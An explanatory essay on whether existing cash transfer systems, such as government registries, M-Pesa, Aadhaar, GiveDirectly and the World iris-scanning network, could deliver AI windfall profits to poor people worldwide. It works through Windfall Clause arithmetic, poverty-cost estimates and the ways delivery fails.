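# Can existing cash transfer systems share AI windfall gains worldwide?

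## What an AI windfall is and how cash reaches people

An AI windfall is profit or share value from artificial intelligence so large that whether to share it beyond its owners becomes a matter of public debate. A cash transfer system is what a government or charity uses to get money to individuals, and it includes registers, identity checks, accounts, payment networks, cash-out points and complaint channels. Governments in India, Kenya, Brazil and elsewhere already pay hundreds of millions of people through such systems. Could the same systems deliver an AI windfall to people everywhere, including the large majority who live in countries with no leading AI company?

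Sharing an AI windfall was a hypothetical idea for years, but it became a practical matter in November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By then it had set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, and its founders had said they would give away most of their wealth. Hardly any of this money has a named recipient yet. Giving cash to ordinary people is one possible use, and how good a use it is depends partly on whether anyone can deliver the cash.

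### The promises so far and whom they would pay

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reach an unprecedented size, defined as 1% or more of the world's annual output. A firm would sign while such profits still look unlikely, so the promise would cost it little in expectation and would earn it some goodwill from staff, customers and governments in the meantime. The firm would pay the money to a "distributor", a separate body that is the other party to the contract. The paper aims to spread the benefits across countries, cultures and income groups, and it sketches three possible distribution systems without choosing one. The Clause would allow direct payments to individuals, along with many other uses.

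Anthropic's commitment is smaller and much more concrete. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund has since received its first shares. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, found a contribution of 846.8 million shares in the company's filing for its stock market listing, which suggests that stockholders approved. The stake was worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November.

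The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic chose this form over a registered charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, including "direct distributions to specific populations". This wording is the closest any of the corporate commitments comes to a cash payment. But Anthropic gave labour market disruption as its example, and the affected workers could live in California or Kenya. It has published no timetable for paying out any money.

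More money could come through Anthropic's employees and co-founders. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company would add about $53 billion in matching shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders' revocable pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic says all these channels together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Employees and founders choose their own causes, though, so global poverty competes with animal welfare, AI safety and many others.

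When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, was left with about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. The Foundation first committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Poor people may well benefit from both, but neither involves giving people cash.

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the AI boom might add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year of intended giving to philanthropy as a whole. *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington, discusses the estimate. Pollard describes the arithmetic behind the lower figure as "napkin math", which seems fair, because it starts from company valuations, which can change quickly. Anthropic's shares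 opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. Still, the range is useful for judging scale. According to CGD, the United States disbursed about $50 billion in foreign aid in 2025, and India spends roughly $210 billion a year on social protection, about twice the top of Ransohoff's range.

Bills in the US Congress for a national AI dividend would pay individuals directly, unlike most of the private commitments, but only Americans would receive the money. This is to be expected of a tax-funded scheme, because the benefits of taxes go mainly to citizens of the country that levies them, as O'Keefe and colleagues noted when they compared their Windfall Clause with taxation. Some private money is also going to Americans. The US Treasury Secretary said in November 2026 that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings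 programme for American children.

### A worked example

The Windfall Clause would set what a firm owes using brackets like those of an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offered one set of brackets as an illustration and said a final version might look quite different. In their example, a firm owes nothing on pre-tax profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. When the proposal came out, only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned enough to leave the bottom bracket. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output.

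Suppose that one AI firm earns 2% of world output in a year, and take world output to be $107 trillion, roughly its size in 2023. (The economy has grown since, and the sums below grow with it.) The firm's profits are then $2.14 trillion, on which it owes:

- nothing on the first $107 billion;
- 1% of the next $963 billion, or $9.6 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $1.07 trillion, or $214 billion.

The total is about $224 billion, a little over 10% of the firm's profits. An equal split among the world's roughly 8.3 billion people gives each person about $27 for the year. CGD counts 847 million people who live on less than $3 a day, and an equal split among only them gives each about $264.

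For most people in rich countries, $27 a year would make little difference. The $264 would add 72 cents a day for people who live on less than $3. That comparison understates what the money would buy, because the $3 line uses dollars adjusted for local prices, and a dollar exchanged for shillings or rupees at the market rate usually buys more than it would in the United States. CGD puts the cost of continuous cash support for everyone in extreme poverty at roughly $500 billion a year, and the whole $224 billion would cover a little under half of that.

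The result depends heavily on how large the firm grows:

| Profits as a share of world output | Profits | Due under the Clause | Per person alive | Per person below $3 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.07 trillion | $9.6 billion | $1 | $11 |
| 2% | $2.14 trillion | $224 billion | $27 | $264 |
| 5% | $5.35 trillion | $866 billion | $104 | $1,022 |
| 10% | $10.7 trillion | $1.94 trillion | $233 | $2,285 |

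Doubling the firm's profits from 1% to 2% of world output multiplies the payment more than twentyfold. But the brackets apply to each firm separately, so ten firms that each earned 0.2% of world output would together owe only about $11 billion on the same combined profits of $2.14 trillion. With these brackets, the Clause would raise substantial sums if one or two firms earned most of the profits, but very little if a dozen very large firms shared them.

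The philanthropy donors have already promised would provide less per person. If every dollar of Ransohoff's range went to people living below $3 a day, each would get between $44 and $118 a year. Selling Anthropic's entire fund at the November price would give each of them a single payment of about $87. With sums this small, the cost of delivery matters a great deal, and so does who delivers the money. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends unconditional cash to poor households, spent about $100 million on its international programmes in 2024 and says it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years. That would still be under 4% of the low end of Ransohoff's range. If much of the windfall is to reach people as cash, most of it will have to go through larger systems, which currently belong to governments.

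### Why a country without AI firms cannot simply tax the windfall

Most AI profits arise outside countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh, which limits what their governments could raise by taxing those profits to pay their citizens. These governments might reasonably prefer that approach, since they would need no foreign donor and could write their own rules.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, include foreign ownership in a simple model of a national economy. Income in the country comes from human work, physical capital (which includes data centres and robots) and AI. If *z* is the share of the country's AI that foreigners own, residents receive only the fraction 1 − *z* of what that AI earns, and the rest goes abroad. Income from physical capital is split the same way, with its own foreign share. So if a country's households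 and businesses pay $1 billion a year for AI services and foreigners own 95% of the AI, $950 million leaves and $50 million stays. Growiec and colleagues add that, for inequality inside such a country, it makes no difference whether the gains go to foreign owners or to autonomous AI systems that nobody controls.

Countries routinely tax foreign companies that have local offices, factories or staff. But a company can sell an AI service over the internet without any of these, which leaves the country to tax the use of AI inside its borders, through a sales tax or a token tax (a levy on the use of generative models). In the example above, a 5% levy would raise about $50 million, though local users would pay some of that through higher prices. A more basic limit is that a poor country can tax only its own spending on AI, which is small, while the windfall comes from spending worldwide.

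Growiec and colleagues also expect the token tax to become less important. In their model, once AI can do every essential task, software becomes abundant and hardware becomes the bottleneck, so income shifts towards the owners of chips, data centres and robots. A tax on that capital would remain important, but capital crosses borders far more easily than workers do. Without cooperation between governments, the researchers expect multinational technology companies to use tax havens and accounting schemes to avoid most of the tax.

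The framework deliberately leaves market structure and people's preferences open, so it does not estimate what Kenya or Bangladesh could actually collect. A country with a large domestic market or valuable minerals might do better than the general picture suggests. But if foreigners own the capital, the income from it goes to them almost by definition, and this holds under most changes to the model. People in countries without AI firms could get a share in two broad ways. They could own some of the capital, as several schemes propose, or somebody who holds the money could send it to them. The second way involves a funder (the company, foundation, fund or state that supplies the money) and a receiving government (the government of the country where recipients live). The money has to get from the funder, past the receiving government, to a person.

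### One payment, step by step

A woman who farms a small plot in western Kenya would receive the $264 from the worked example as $22 a month.

To pay a recipient, someone has to know that she exists and where she lives. Many governments keep a social registry, a database of households that officials use to decide who qualifies for benefits. If the payment is universal, living in the area is enough to qualify. If it goes only to the poor, somebody has to judge whether she is poor, which is hard where few people have payslips. A common solution is a proxy means test. A field worker notes things that are easy to check, such as whether her roof is thatch or iron and how many goats she keeps, and a formula uses this information to estimate her standard of living. The estimate can be wrong, and the registry becomes outdated as people marry, move, have children and die.

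**The identity check.** The system then has to confirm that the woman claiming the money is the woman on the list, and that she is listed only once. In Kenya she would usually show a national identity card. India ties many benefits to Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number that the government issues after recording a person's fingerprints and irises. This step stops people from enrolling twice and officials from enrolling people who don't exist. It can also shut out a real person whose card has a misspelt name or whose fingertips are worn smooth by farm work.

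**The account.** She needs an account to receive the money. In India this would normally be a bank account. In Kenya it would probably be mobile money, which is money held on a phone account. The best-known service is M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. To open an account, she registers a SIM card in her name and chooses a secret PIN. She needs a handset, but the cheapest ones work, and no internet connection is required. GiveDirectly offers phones to recipients for about $15 and usually subtracts the price from the first payment, as Pollard reported. That is tolerable out of $264 a year, but it would take a third of the first year's money if she received $44, the low end of what promised philanthropy could give each person in extreme poverty.

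A bank or currency dealer converts the funder's dollars into shillings. The programme sends the payment company a file with names, phone numbers and amounts, and the company credits all the accounts in one batch. The woman gets a text message with her new balance. Safaricom has raised her recorded balance without moving any physical cash, and an equal sum of ordinary money sits in the bank accounts that back all M-Pesa customers' balances.

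**The cash-out.** She can pay some shops directly from her phone, but she will want notes for much of what she buys. She gets them from an agent, typically a shopkeeper who has signed up with the phone company. She enters the agent's number, the amount and her PIN. Her electronic balance falls by $22 plus a fee, the agent's rises by $22, and the agent hands her the cash. A deposit works the same way in reverse. Agents earn a commission on each transaction and have to balance their stocks of notes and electronic money. A cash programme strains their supply of notes. If 200 neighbours receive $22 on the same morning and all want notes, the village's agents need $4,400 in cash. If the agents have run out, she has to come back the next day or spend part of the money on a bus fare to the next town.

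Recipients need a way to complain if the text message never arrives, the agent charges them twice, or a relative knows their PIN. This could be a free phone line, an office or a village committee. The programme needs these complaints too, because its payment file records only what left the funder's account, and only recipients can report how much they ended up with.

### Measuring what goes wrong

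Four ratios describe how well this kind of system works. It helps to understand them before looking at real figures, because the same words mean different things in different audits and news reports.

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 adults, 400 are poor enough to qualify for a payment of $100. The programme pays 350 people, of whom 300 qualify. The other 50 are either better off than the formula estimated or duplicates. A local official takes $5 from every payment. The programme also spends $3,325 on surveys, enrolment and transfer fees.

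- *Exclusion error* is the share of entitled people who get nothing. Here it is 100 out of 400, or 25%.
- *Inclusion error* is the share of payments that go to people who are not entitled, including duplicate and invented recipients. Here it is 50 out of 350, or about 14%.
- *Leakage* is the share of the money paid out that does not reach the people it was meant for. The programme paid out $35,000, and the 300 entitled recipients got $95 each, or $28,500. The missing $6,500 is about 19%.
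- *Delivery cost* is what the programme spends on finding, enrolling and paying people, per dollar they receive. All 350 recipients together got $33,250, so the cost is 10 cents on the dollar.

Inclusion error and leakage overlap. The $5,000 that went to the 50 people who do not qualify counts in both, so adding the two percentages would count it twice. Leakage does not capture exclusion error, however. A programme could pay one entitled person in full, miss the other 399 and report zero leakage. A low leakage figure is therefore weak evidence that a system serves poor people well, unless it comes with a count of those missed. An inclusion error also need not involve theft, since some recipients, like the neighbour with the misleading roof, have done nothing wrong.

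All four figures also depend on whom the programme set out to pay. A universal payment goes to everyone in a place, whatever their income, while a targeted payment goes only to people who meet a test, usually of poverty. If the district switched to a universal payment, the better-off neighbours would become entitled to it. The inclusion error would drop to little more than the duplicates, although the same neighbours would still be receiving money. Error rates alone are therefore a poor way to compare the two designs, because a payment that is an error under one can be correct under the other.

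A fairer comparison holds the budget fixed and measures how much reaches the poorest 400 people. Under the targeted programme they received $28,500 of the $35,000, or 81 cents of each dollar. Under a universal payment of $35 per adult they would receive $14,000, or 40 cents of each dollar, even if nobody skimmed anything. The 100 poor people whom the targeted programme missed would gain $35 each, but the 300 it reached would get $35 each instead of $95.

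## The case that existing systems are good enough

Most supporters of cash transfers accept that payment systems lose some money and miss some people. They think the systems still work well enough and mainly lack a funder.

In *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* (2023), the journalist Dylan Matthews applied this view to the Windfall Clause, which left open who should get the money. He wanted a monthly basic income for as many people on earth as possible. If there was too little money for everyone, he wanted payments to start in the poorest countries that have decent financial infrastructure. He wrote that M-Pesa is "more than good enough".

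Matthews favored cash more because of uncertainty and power than because of payment technology. Nobody knows which charitable projects will still matter in a world that AI has transformed (malaria may be gone by then), but people can use cash for whatever they turn out to need. Giving cash to everyone also lets an AI company avoid arguments about values, and it keeps a handful of foundation managers from controlling an enormous sum. Matthews guessed that if the US Congress taxed the same profits instead, at most 1% of the proceeds would go to poor people abroad.

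Matthews made the remark about M-Pesa in passing and offered no evidence for it. A programme that followed his rule for where to start, and waited for decent infrastructure, could also miss many of the poorest people, because the poorest countries often have weak payment networks. Kenya, where M-Pesa began, is much richer than Malawi or Niger.

### An income floor that rises

Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share the gains from AI, also wants to start with the poorest. In *The Missing Institution*, she describes a future in which AI does a growing share of valuable work and the income goes to AI labs, cloud providers, chipmakers and large corporate users. Countries that depend on cheap labour or on money sent home by migrants would lose income, and they have the least tax revenue to cushion the loss.

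She proposes a global dividend, a regular payment that each person could claim as a right. She justifies it by arguing that AI companies built their systems from public data and knowledge that humanity accumulated over centuries. A worldwide investment fund would hold part of the AI wealth and pay people from it. While the fund was small, it would guarantee a minimum income only in the poorest communities. As it grew, it would raise the minimum and cover more people.

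Yelizarova points to two smaller funds as precedents. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from oil revenue, typically $1,000 to $2,000, but the state can cut it when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their claim. A global fund would need similar legal protection, but no world legislature exists to provide it.

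She doubts that the Windfall Clause could finance the dividend, since companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits. Her alternatives include shares in AI firms, fees from companies that automate large parts of their workforce, and taxes. She says little about how payments would reach each person, and expects the early payments to help build the infrastructure for later ones. Her plan therefore depends on working delivery systems, but she gives no evidence that they exist.

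### What GiveDirectly could deliver

GiveDirectly, which has practical experience with cash transfers, wrote in 2023 that a transfer to half a billion people would be very complex but "essentially possible" with existing technology and organisations. It also estimated that less than 5% of official foreign aid was given as cash, which suggests that donors' choices have limited cash aid at least as much as any technical constraint.

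It is now running a $198 million programme in Malawi for up to 230,000 adults in two districts, according to *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026). Each adult gets about $700, roughly Malawi's annual economic output per person.

GiveDirectly's estimates of how much it could deliver have risen quickly. The $1.4 billion that CGD cited covers the three years from 2025 to 2027, according to GiveDirectly, or less than $500 million a year. In July 2025, GiveDirectly's *From proven to fit-for-purpose* gave a goal of $5 billion by 2035. The charity then had $90 million to deliver that year and said it could handle more than $250 million. GiveDirectly's *What happens to your donation?* now describes plans to be able to deliver $5 billion *a year* by 2028, and names funding, rather than readiness, as the constraint.

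That would be fifty times what it spent on international programmes in 2024. Nick Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive when he wrote *The Absorption Problem* in mid-2026, gives good reasons for caution. During the pandemic in 2020, GiveDirectly increased its annual deliveries from $40 million to about $250 million. The money reached hundreds of thousands of families, but the jump "nearly broke us", he writes, and in several places the charity avoided catastrophe by luck. Opening in a new country takes one to two years, partly because a minister or president often has to approve it. Monitoring $5 billion a year for fraud requires a different system from monitoring $250 million, and that system has to be in place before the money is sent. The world's largest charities that run their own programmes spend $2–3 billion a year, and most took decades to reach that size.

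Allardice still thinks cash is easier to expand than other kinds of aid, and he may be right. But $5 billion a year is a goal, and the most GiveDirectly has shown it can deliver is about a twentieth of that.

GiveDirectly has also moved away from the monthly payments that Matthews wanted. It is finishing a long basic income study in Kenya but no longer starts broad basic income programmes in Africa, because single large payments did better on most economic measures at the same cost.

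### How much money would be enough

If money is what is missing, the amount matters. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate. One of its five researchers, Paul Niehaus, is a co-founder of GiveDirectly. *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost* (Levitt, 2026) describes how the project grew out of Levitt's hunch that somebody could work out the figure.

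Someone who lives on $1.50 a day needs another 65 cents a day to reach the older international poverty line of $2.15. The total of all such shortfalls, known as the poverty gap, is about 0.08% of world output. To pay each person exactly what they lack, governments would need to know how far below the line each person is, and they do not. The surveys that measure living standards typically cover between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

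Sahoo and colleagues therefore asked how cheaply a programme could reduce poverty using only information its staff could check. They used household surveys from 23 countries, which are home to half of the world's extremely poor people. The surveys record each household's consumption, along with facts such as its size, schooling, appliances, work and region. The researchers used between 40 and 411 of these facts, depending on the country. They left out income because it is hard to verify, and ethnicity, religion and caste because basing payments on them could be politically or ethically unacceptable.

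From this they learned a rule that sets a payment *t*(*X*) for a household with checkable traits *X*. If *Y* is what each person in the household consumes per day before the payment, *c* is the poverty line and *B* is the budget per person, the rule solves:

minimise E[max(0, *c* − *Y* − *t*(*X*))], subject to E[*t*(*X*)] ≤ *B* and *t*(*X*) ≥ 0

E is the average over the population, so the rule minimizes the average remaining shortfall within the budget. An extra cent for every household of one type reduces the shortfall only among those still below the line. The next cent therefore reduces the shortfall most when it goes to the type with the largest share still poor. The rule keeps raising payments to whichever type that is, until the share still poor is equal across all the types it pays.

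Suppose the budget is large enough to leave 5% of each type below the line. Among families with thatched roofs, the poorest 5% live on less than $1.15 per person per day. The rule gives every thatched-roof family $1.00 per person per day, which lifts all but those 5% to at least $2.15. Among families with tin roofs, the poorest 5% live on less than $1.95, so each tin-roof family gets 20 cents per person. A thatched-roof family living on $1.80 per person needs only 35 cents but gets the full dollar, because the programme cannot distinguish it from poorer families with the same roof. To leave only 1% below the line, the programme has to base payments on the needs of even poorer families, which increases the overpayment.

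The researchers minimised the shortfall rather than the number of poor people. With perfect information, minimising the number would favour people just under the line, since a few cents would lift each of them over it, and neglect the poorest. In the survey data, minimising the shortfall reduced the number of poor people at least as cheaply as minimising that number directly. The team fitted its rules on 60% of the households in each survey and measured the results on the other 40%.

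The target was to cut extreme poverty from 12% to 1% in the 23 countries. The yearly costs come from Sahoo and colleagues, and for the proxy means test and the equal payments within each country they follow from the ratios that the team reports:

| Method | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Perfect information, for the same cut in the poverty gap | $31 billion |
| Payments that vary with checkable traits | $170 billion |
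| One payment size per country, for selected households | $243 billion |
| Standard proxy means test | about $290 billion |
| Equal payments to everyone within each country | about $330 billion |
| $2.15 a day for everyone | about $895 billion |

Imperfect information thus multiplies the cost by 5.5, but the best rule still costs 19% as much as a full basic income. The middle rows matter more for existing systems, because many programmes pay one or a few fixed amounts and choose recipients with a proxy means test. Used in the standard way, this approach is only modestly cheaper than paying everyone in a country the same amount. Much of the best rule's saving comes from varying the size of payments more finely than most governments do now.

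The saving from targeting also varies greatly between countries. In Malawi, where 70% of people were below the line according to the survey, universal payments cost little more than targeted ones. Targeting saves far more in India or Colombia, where the extremely poor are a small minority. Matthews's universal payment therefore makes good sense in some of the poorest countries but would be very expensive in most others.

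Cutting global extreme poverty to 1% would cost about $318 billion a year, or 0.3% of world output, compared with 0.21% for rich countries' foreign aid in 2023. The estimate covers countries without suitable surveys by extrapolating from how the ratio of the achievable cost to the poverty gap changes with a country's poverty rate. The $224 billion that one very successful AI firm would owe in the Windfall Clause example would cover about 70% of the annual cost. The AI philanthropy that Nan Ransohoff expects would cover between 12% and 31%.

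Levitt contrasts the $318 billion with $895 billion for a basic income, but the $895 billion covers only the 23 countries, so a worldwide basic income would cost much more. CGD's figure of roughly $500 billion can also cause confusion because it uses the newer $3 poverty line, which raises the cost in the 23 countries from $170 billion to $268 billion.

Sahoo and colleagues leave out delivery failure, the largest omission for judging whether payment systems work. They assume that everyone the rule selects is enrolled and paid and that nobody takes a cut, so they add each payment in full to the household's consumption. They also leave out administrative costs, which they expect to be a small share of the total because registering a household generally costs $1–3 and payment fees are low. They warn that countries without identity or payment systems would need larger upfront investments.

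The survey data add further uncertainty. Most of the surveys are several years old, and families often move across the poverty line from year to year, so a programme would need regular new surveys to keep its rule accurate. Surveys also undercount refugees and displaced people. Paying all of them the full $2.15 a day would raise the worldwide cost from 0.3% to at most 0.34% of output. The 23 countries do not include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has one of the world's largest poor populations, and the team dropped Afghanistan and Somalia because they lacked reliable price conversions. The worldwide total therefore depends on extrapolation for some of the places where delivery is hardest.

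Sahoo and colleagues also assume that the money comes on top of existing benefits. If governments cut their own programmes when the windfall arrived, reaching 1% would cost more. They leave out effects on exchange rates and local businesses, and growth in local business could lower the true cost. The total is best read as the cost of the transfers alone, assuming delivery works.

### Paying people directly or through governments

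GiveDirectly's own staff enrol people and arrange their payments. A funder could instead put its money into the receiving government's cash programmes. The first reason to do so is scale. GiveDirectly has paid about 2 million people since 2009, by Levitt's account, and governments paid hundreds of times as many during the pandemic.

By the World Bank's count, new or enlarged cash payments reached roughly 1.36 billion people in 2020 and 2021, about one in six people alive. India sent 500 rupees a month for three months to around 200 million women who already had basic bank accounts. Pakistan paid 12,000 rupees, then about $75, to each of nearly 15 million families. Brazil's emergency aid and Togo's phone-based scheme also reached people who had not been on any benefit register. Supporters of government systems see this as a natural experiment in which payments often arrived within weeks of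 finance ministries releasing the money.

Cash transfers during the pandemic are strong evidence that governments can send money quickly and on a huge scale, but weaker evidence that they can deliver it well. The coverage figures rely heavily on government reports, and many schemes paid only once or for a few months. Low-income countries covered a much smaller share of their people than richer countries did, and sharing a windfall with the poorest people would depend most on those countries. They had less money to spend and weaker systems, so it is unclear from the pandemic alone which of the two held them back.

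Supporters of India's public digital systems argue that poorer countries could build similar ones. An Indian ministry can send a payment to a person's Aadhaar number without knowing which bank they use, because a central switch directs the money to the account linked to that number. Once those links exist, new programmes can use them too. *OpenAI's Nonprofit Windfall* (2026), a blog post, proposes that the OpenAI Foundation send money to poor people through Aadhaar and UPI, India's instant payment network, and promises "near-zero leakage". Even if an audit confirmed that, a large share of eligible people could still be left out.

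The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work and social protection, recommended in 2012 that countries guarantee basic income security through their own laws, as part of "social protection floors". People with a legal right to a benefit can appeal when it fails to arrive, while people who receive money from a charity usually depend on the charity's own complaints process.

Funders can use these systems through the World Bank without negotiating with each government from scratch. A donor can set up a trust fund at the Bank for a particular purpose, and the Bank can combine the money with its own loans to government cash programmes. CGD reports that the Bank's trust funds disbursed $26.6 billion in 2025, 42% more than the year before, and argues that donors' contributions often limit these funds more than the Bank's capacity does. That total covers many kinds of aid,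 so although the Bank can move money on this scale, it may not be able to pay out as much in cash.

Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026), in *End of extreme poverty*, make perhaps the best case for working through governments. They argue that a programme which bypasses the state "cannot be replicated at scale even if it succeeds", because it leaves behind no trained officials, registers or monitoring. The group includes Michael Faye, another co-founder of GiveDirectly, and Joshua Blumenstock, who worked on the cost estimate, so the disagreement is not simply between charities and officials.

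Kharas and colleagues propose that one or more wealthy donors provide $1 billion a year for five years for a national trial in a willing country. The partners would set criteria for success in advance, and independent experts would advise on the trial and help keep its findings credible. They call this a "no-lose proposal", since millions of people would get money whatever happened. That goes too far, because the same $5 billion could buy vaccines or other aid. But they acknowledge that nobody has tested how foreign-funded cash affects exchange rates and national politics at this scale, which is why they want the trial.

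Allardice is sceptical of handing programmes to governments. He cites a Kenyan experiment that randomly assigned the same contract-teacher programme to a charity or to the government. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations under the charity, a solid gain for a school programme, but researchers detected no gain under the government. Cash transfers may do better under government because their benefit depends less on how well employees work each day. The result is still a reason for caution, since enrolment and complaints depend on officials.

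Charities cannot avoid dealing with governments either. GiveDirectly once gave little attention to government relations in Uganda. During a tense political period, rumours spread that its transfers were meant to buy votes, and the charity had no allies in government to vouch for it. The authorities shut it down, and GiveDirectly took two years to recover.

Direct payment looks attractive for the first few billion dollars in countries that permit it, particularly where state programmes are weak. At $318 billion a year, governments would have to deliver most of the money. Matthews wanted AI companies to fund payments through host governments, with audits to check where the money went.

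For existing systems to be good enough at that scale, several claims have to hold:

1. Nearly all the money reaches the intended people, even when programmes grow quickly. If a fifth leaked away, delivering the $318 billion in transfers would take almost $400 billion.
2. Registers and identity checks find almost every poor person. In the 23 countries, missing one poor person in ten would leave 1.2% of the population in extreme poverty, so the 1% target would be out of reach however generous the payments to everyone else.
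3. Delivery stays cheap, including for people in remote areas and for payments of only a few dozen dollars a year.
4. The money makes recipients lastingly better off without making their neighbours worse off.
5. Poor economies can absorb yearly transfers that would average 11% of national output across the 23 countries, without price rises or currency movements cancelling most of the gain.
6. Funders keep paying, and receiving governments keep letting the money through, after elections and changes of leadership.

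## The case for a new worldwide identity and payment network

Paying an AI windfall through governments means working with nearly 200 national systems that don't share registers or rules. Some technologists doubt that these systems will ever merge, and want to build a new network that enrols and pays people without going through their governments.

Supporters of a new network argue that a worldwide dividend has to count each living person once, which national registers cannot do because each covers only one country. Someone with papers from both Kenya and Uganda could collect two payments, and a refugee whom neither state recognises would collect none. To catch duplicates, governments would have to compare their biometric databases with one another, which few would agree to. Hundreds of millions of people also have no official proof of identity, and others live under governments that might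 take the money or withhold it from opponents. Supporters add that anyone with a smartphone and an internet connection can hold digital dollars, so banks are no longer the only way to send money abroad.

Double counting across borders matters only if everyone on earth is owed the money. GiveDirectly's programme in two districts of Malawi does not need to check whether a recipient is also on a list in Peru. Even in the earlier example of $27 a year for everybody, a person with two passports would cost the fund only an extra $27. Fake identities are a bigger danger, since one fraudster could create thousands. The point about hostile governments is harder to answer, because better registers in Myanmar would not help the Rohingya, most of whom Myanmar refuses to recognise as citizens.

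The new network would rest on proof of personhood, a check that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. Blaise, who is developing an experiment in global democracy and basic income called the World Association, considers such checks affordable or even free. The largest such system is World, launched in 2023 as Worldcoin. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind it. WorldDAO's *Introducing Worldcoin*, a copy of an older project white paper, presents it as "a potential path to AI-funded UBI", or universal basic income.

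### How World enrols a person

A new user installs an app, and her phone creates two linked keys. The private key stays on the phone and creates a signature that only she can make. Anyone can use the public key to check that signature.

She then visits an Orb, a camera-equipped metal sphere that photographs her irises and checks that she is a living person. The Orb converts each iris pattern into an iris code, a string of ones and zeros. Two codes from the same eye differ in relatively few places, while codes from different people differ in almost half. The system compares her code with the code of everyone already enrolled. If none is close enough to match, it adds her public key to a list on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly.

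When she claims a payment, her phone produces a mathematical proof that its key is on the list, without revealing which key. It also sends a tag that depends on her private key and the particular payment. A second claim for the same payment would produce the same tag, so the system would reject it. WorldDAO explains that the issuer can tell whether a user has already claimed tokens without learning anything else about her.

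Checking for duplicates gets harder as the list grows. If *f* is the chance that two different people's codes match by accident and *N* is the number of people enrolled, the chance that the system wrongly rejects an honest newcomer is about *N* × *f*, as long as the result is small. If *f* is one in 100 billion, the system would wrongly reject about one honest newcomer in 5,500 with 18 million people enrolled, and about one in twelve with the whole world enrolled. A stricter definition of a match would reduce these mistakes but let more real duplicates through.

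The comparison also requires someone to keep the codes. Tools for Humanity originally ran the comparison on its own server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. World now splits each code into random-looking shares and gives them to separate organisations. For example, the number 7 could be split into 52 for one organisation and −45 for another. Neither share reveals anything alone, but the organisations can still add hidden numbers together by each adding up their own shares. More elaborate versions of this method let them compare iris codes that none of them can read.

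World deleted the old codes after this change, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes*. The security firm Least Authority audited the first version of the new method and confirmed that no single party held a full code. But it found that the software did not yet encrypt the queries containing the shares, and that the method had no formal specification or security proof. World has since upgraded the system. Each computing node now uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025), so few organisations could afford to run one.

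By July 2026, World had scanned just over 18 million people, and more than 39 million had joined the network (Unchained, 2026). Only the 18 million matter for a dividend, because the other members have not shown that they are unique. The people scanned live mostly in Latin America, Africa and Asia (Privacy Guides, 2025). Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that about 1.1 million of the 17.9 million people scanned as of April were in North America.

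World has therefore enrolled about 0.2% of humanity. It had reached 10 million people in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*, so it added about 8 million in eighteen months. At that pace, enrolling the 847 million people below $3 a day would take more than 150 years, even if World scanned only them. India's Aadhaar, which also uses iris scans, passed a billion people in about six years. This shows that iris scanning can work at a very large scale, but Aadhaar had the backing of a state, which could tie the ID number to benefits people already wanted.

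World attracts people mainly by giving its own cryptocurrency, Worldcoin (WLD), to those who complete the scan in countries that allow it. Everyone alive is in principle eligible for a share, but the project capped the supply at 10 billion tokens for the first fifteen years, which is little more than one per person. According to a white paper passage quoted in Finxter's *Worldcoin*, the project may also end the recurring grants after a few years and keep only a welcome grant. The token isn't backed by AI profits, so it is worth only what traders will pay for it. A funder with money to distribute would probably want World's list of people but pay them in something with a more stable value.

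### Paying in digital dollars

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The issuer keeps dollars and short-term US government debt in reserve. A funder could buy $22 of tokens for each recipient and send them straight to the recipient's phone. Each transfer settles within seconds or minutes, at any hour, and costs a fraction of a cent on the cheaper ledgers.

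Sending the tokens is nearly free, but the woman in western Kenya still needs shillings. She has to sell the tokens to an exchange or a local dealer, who pays her through M-Pesa, and then withdraw cash from the same village agent as before. If the dealer keeps 2%, she loses 44 cents of her $22, plus the agent's fee.

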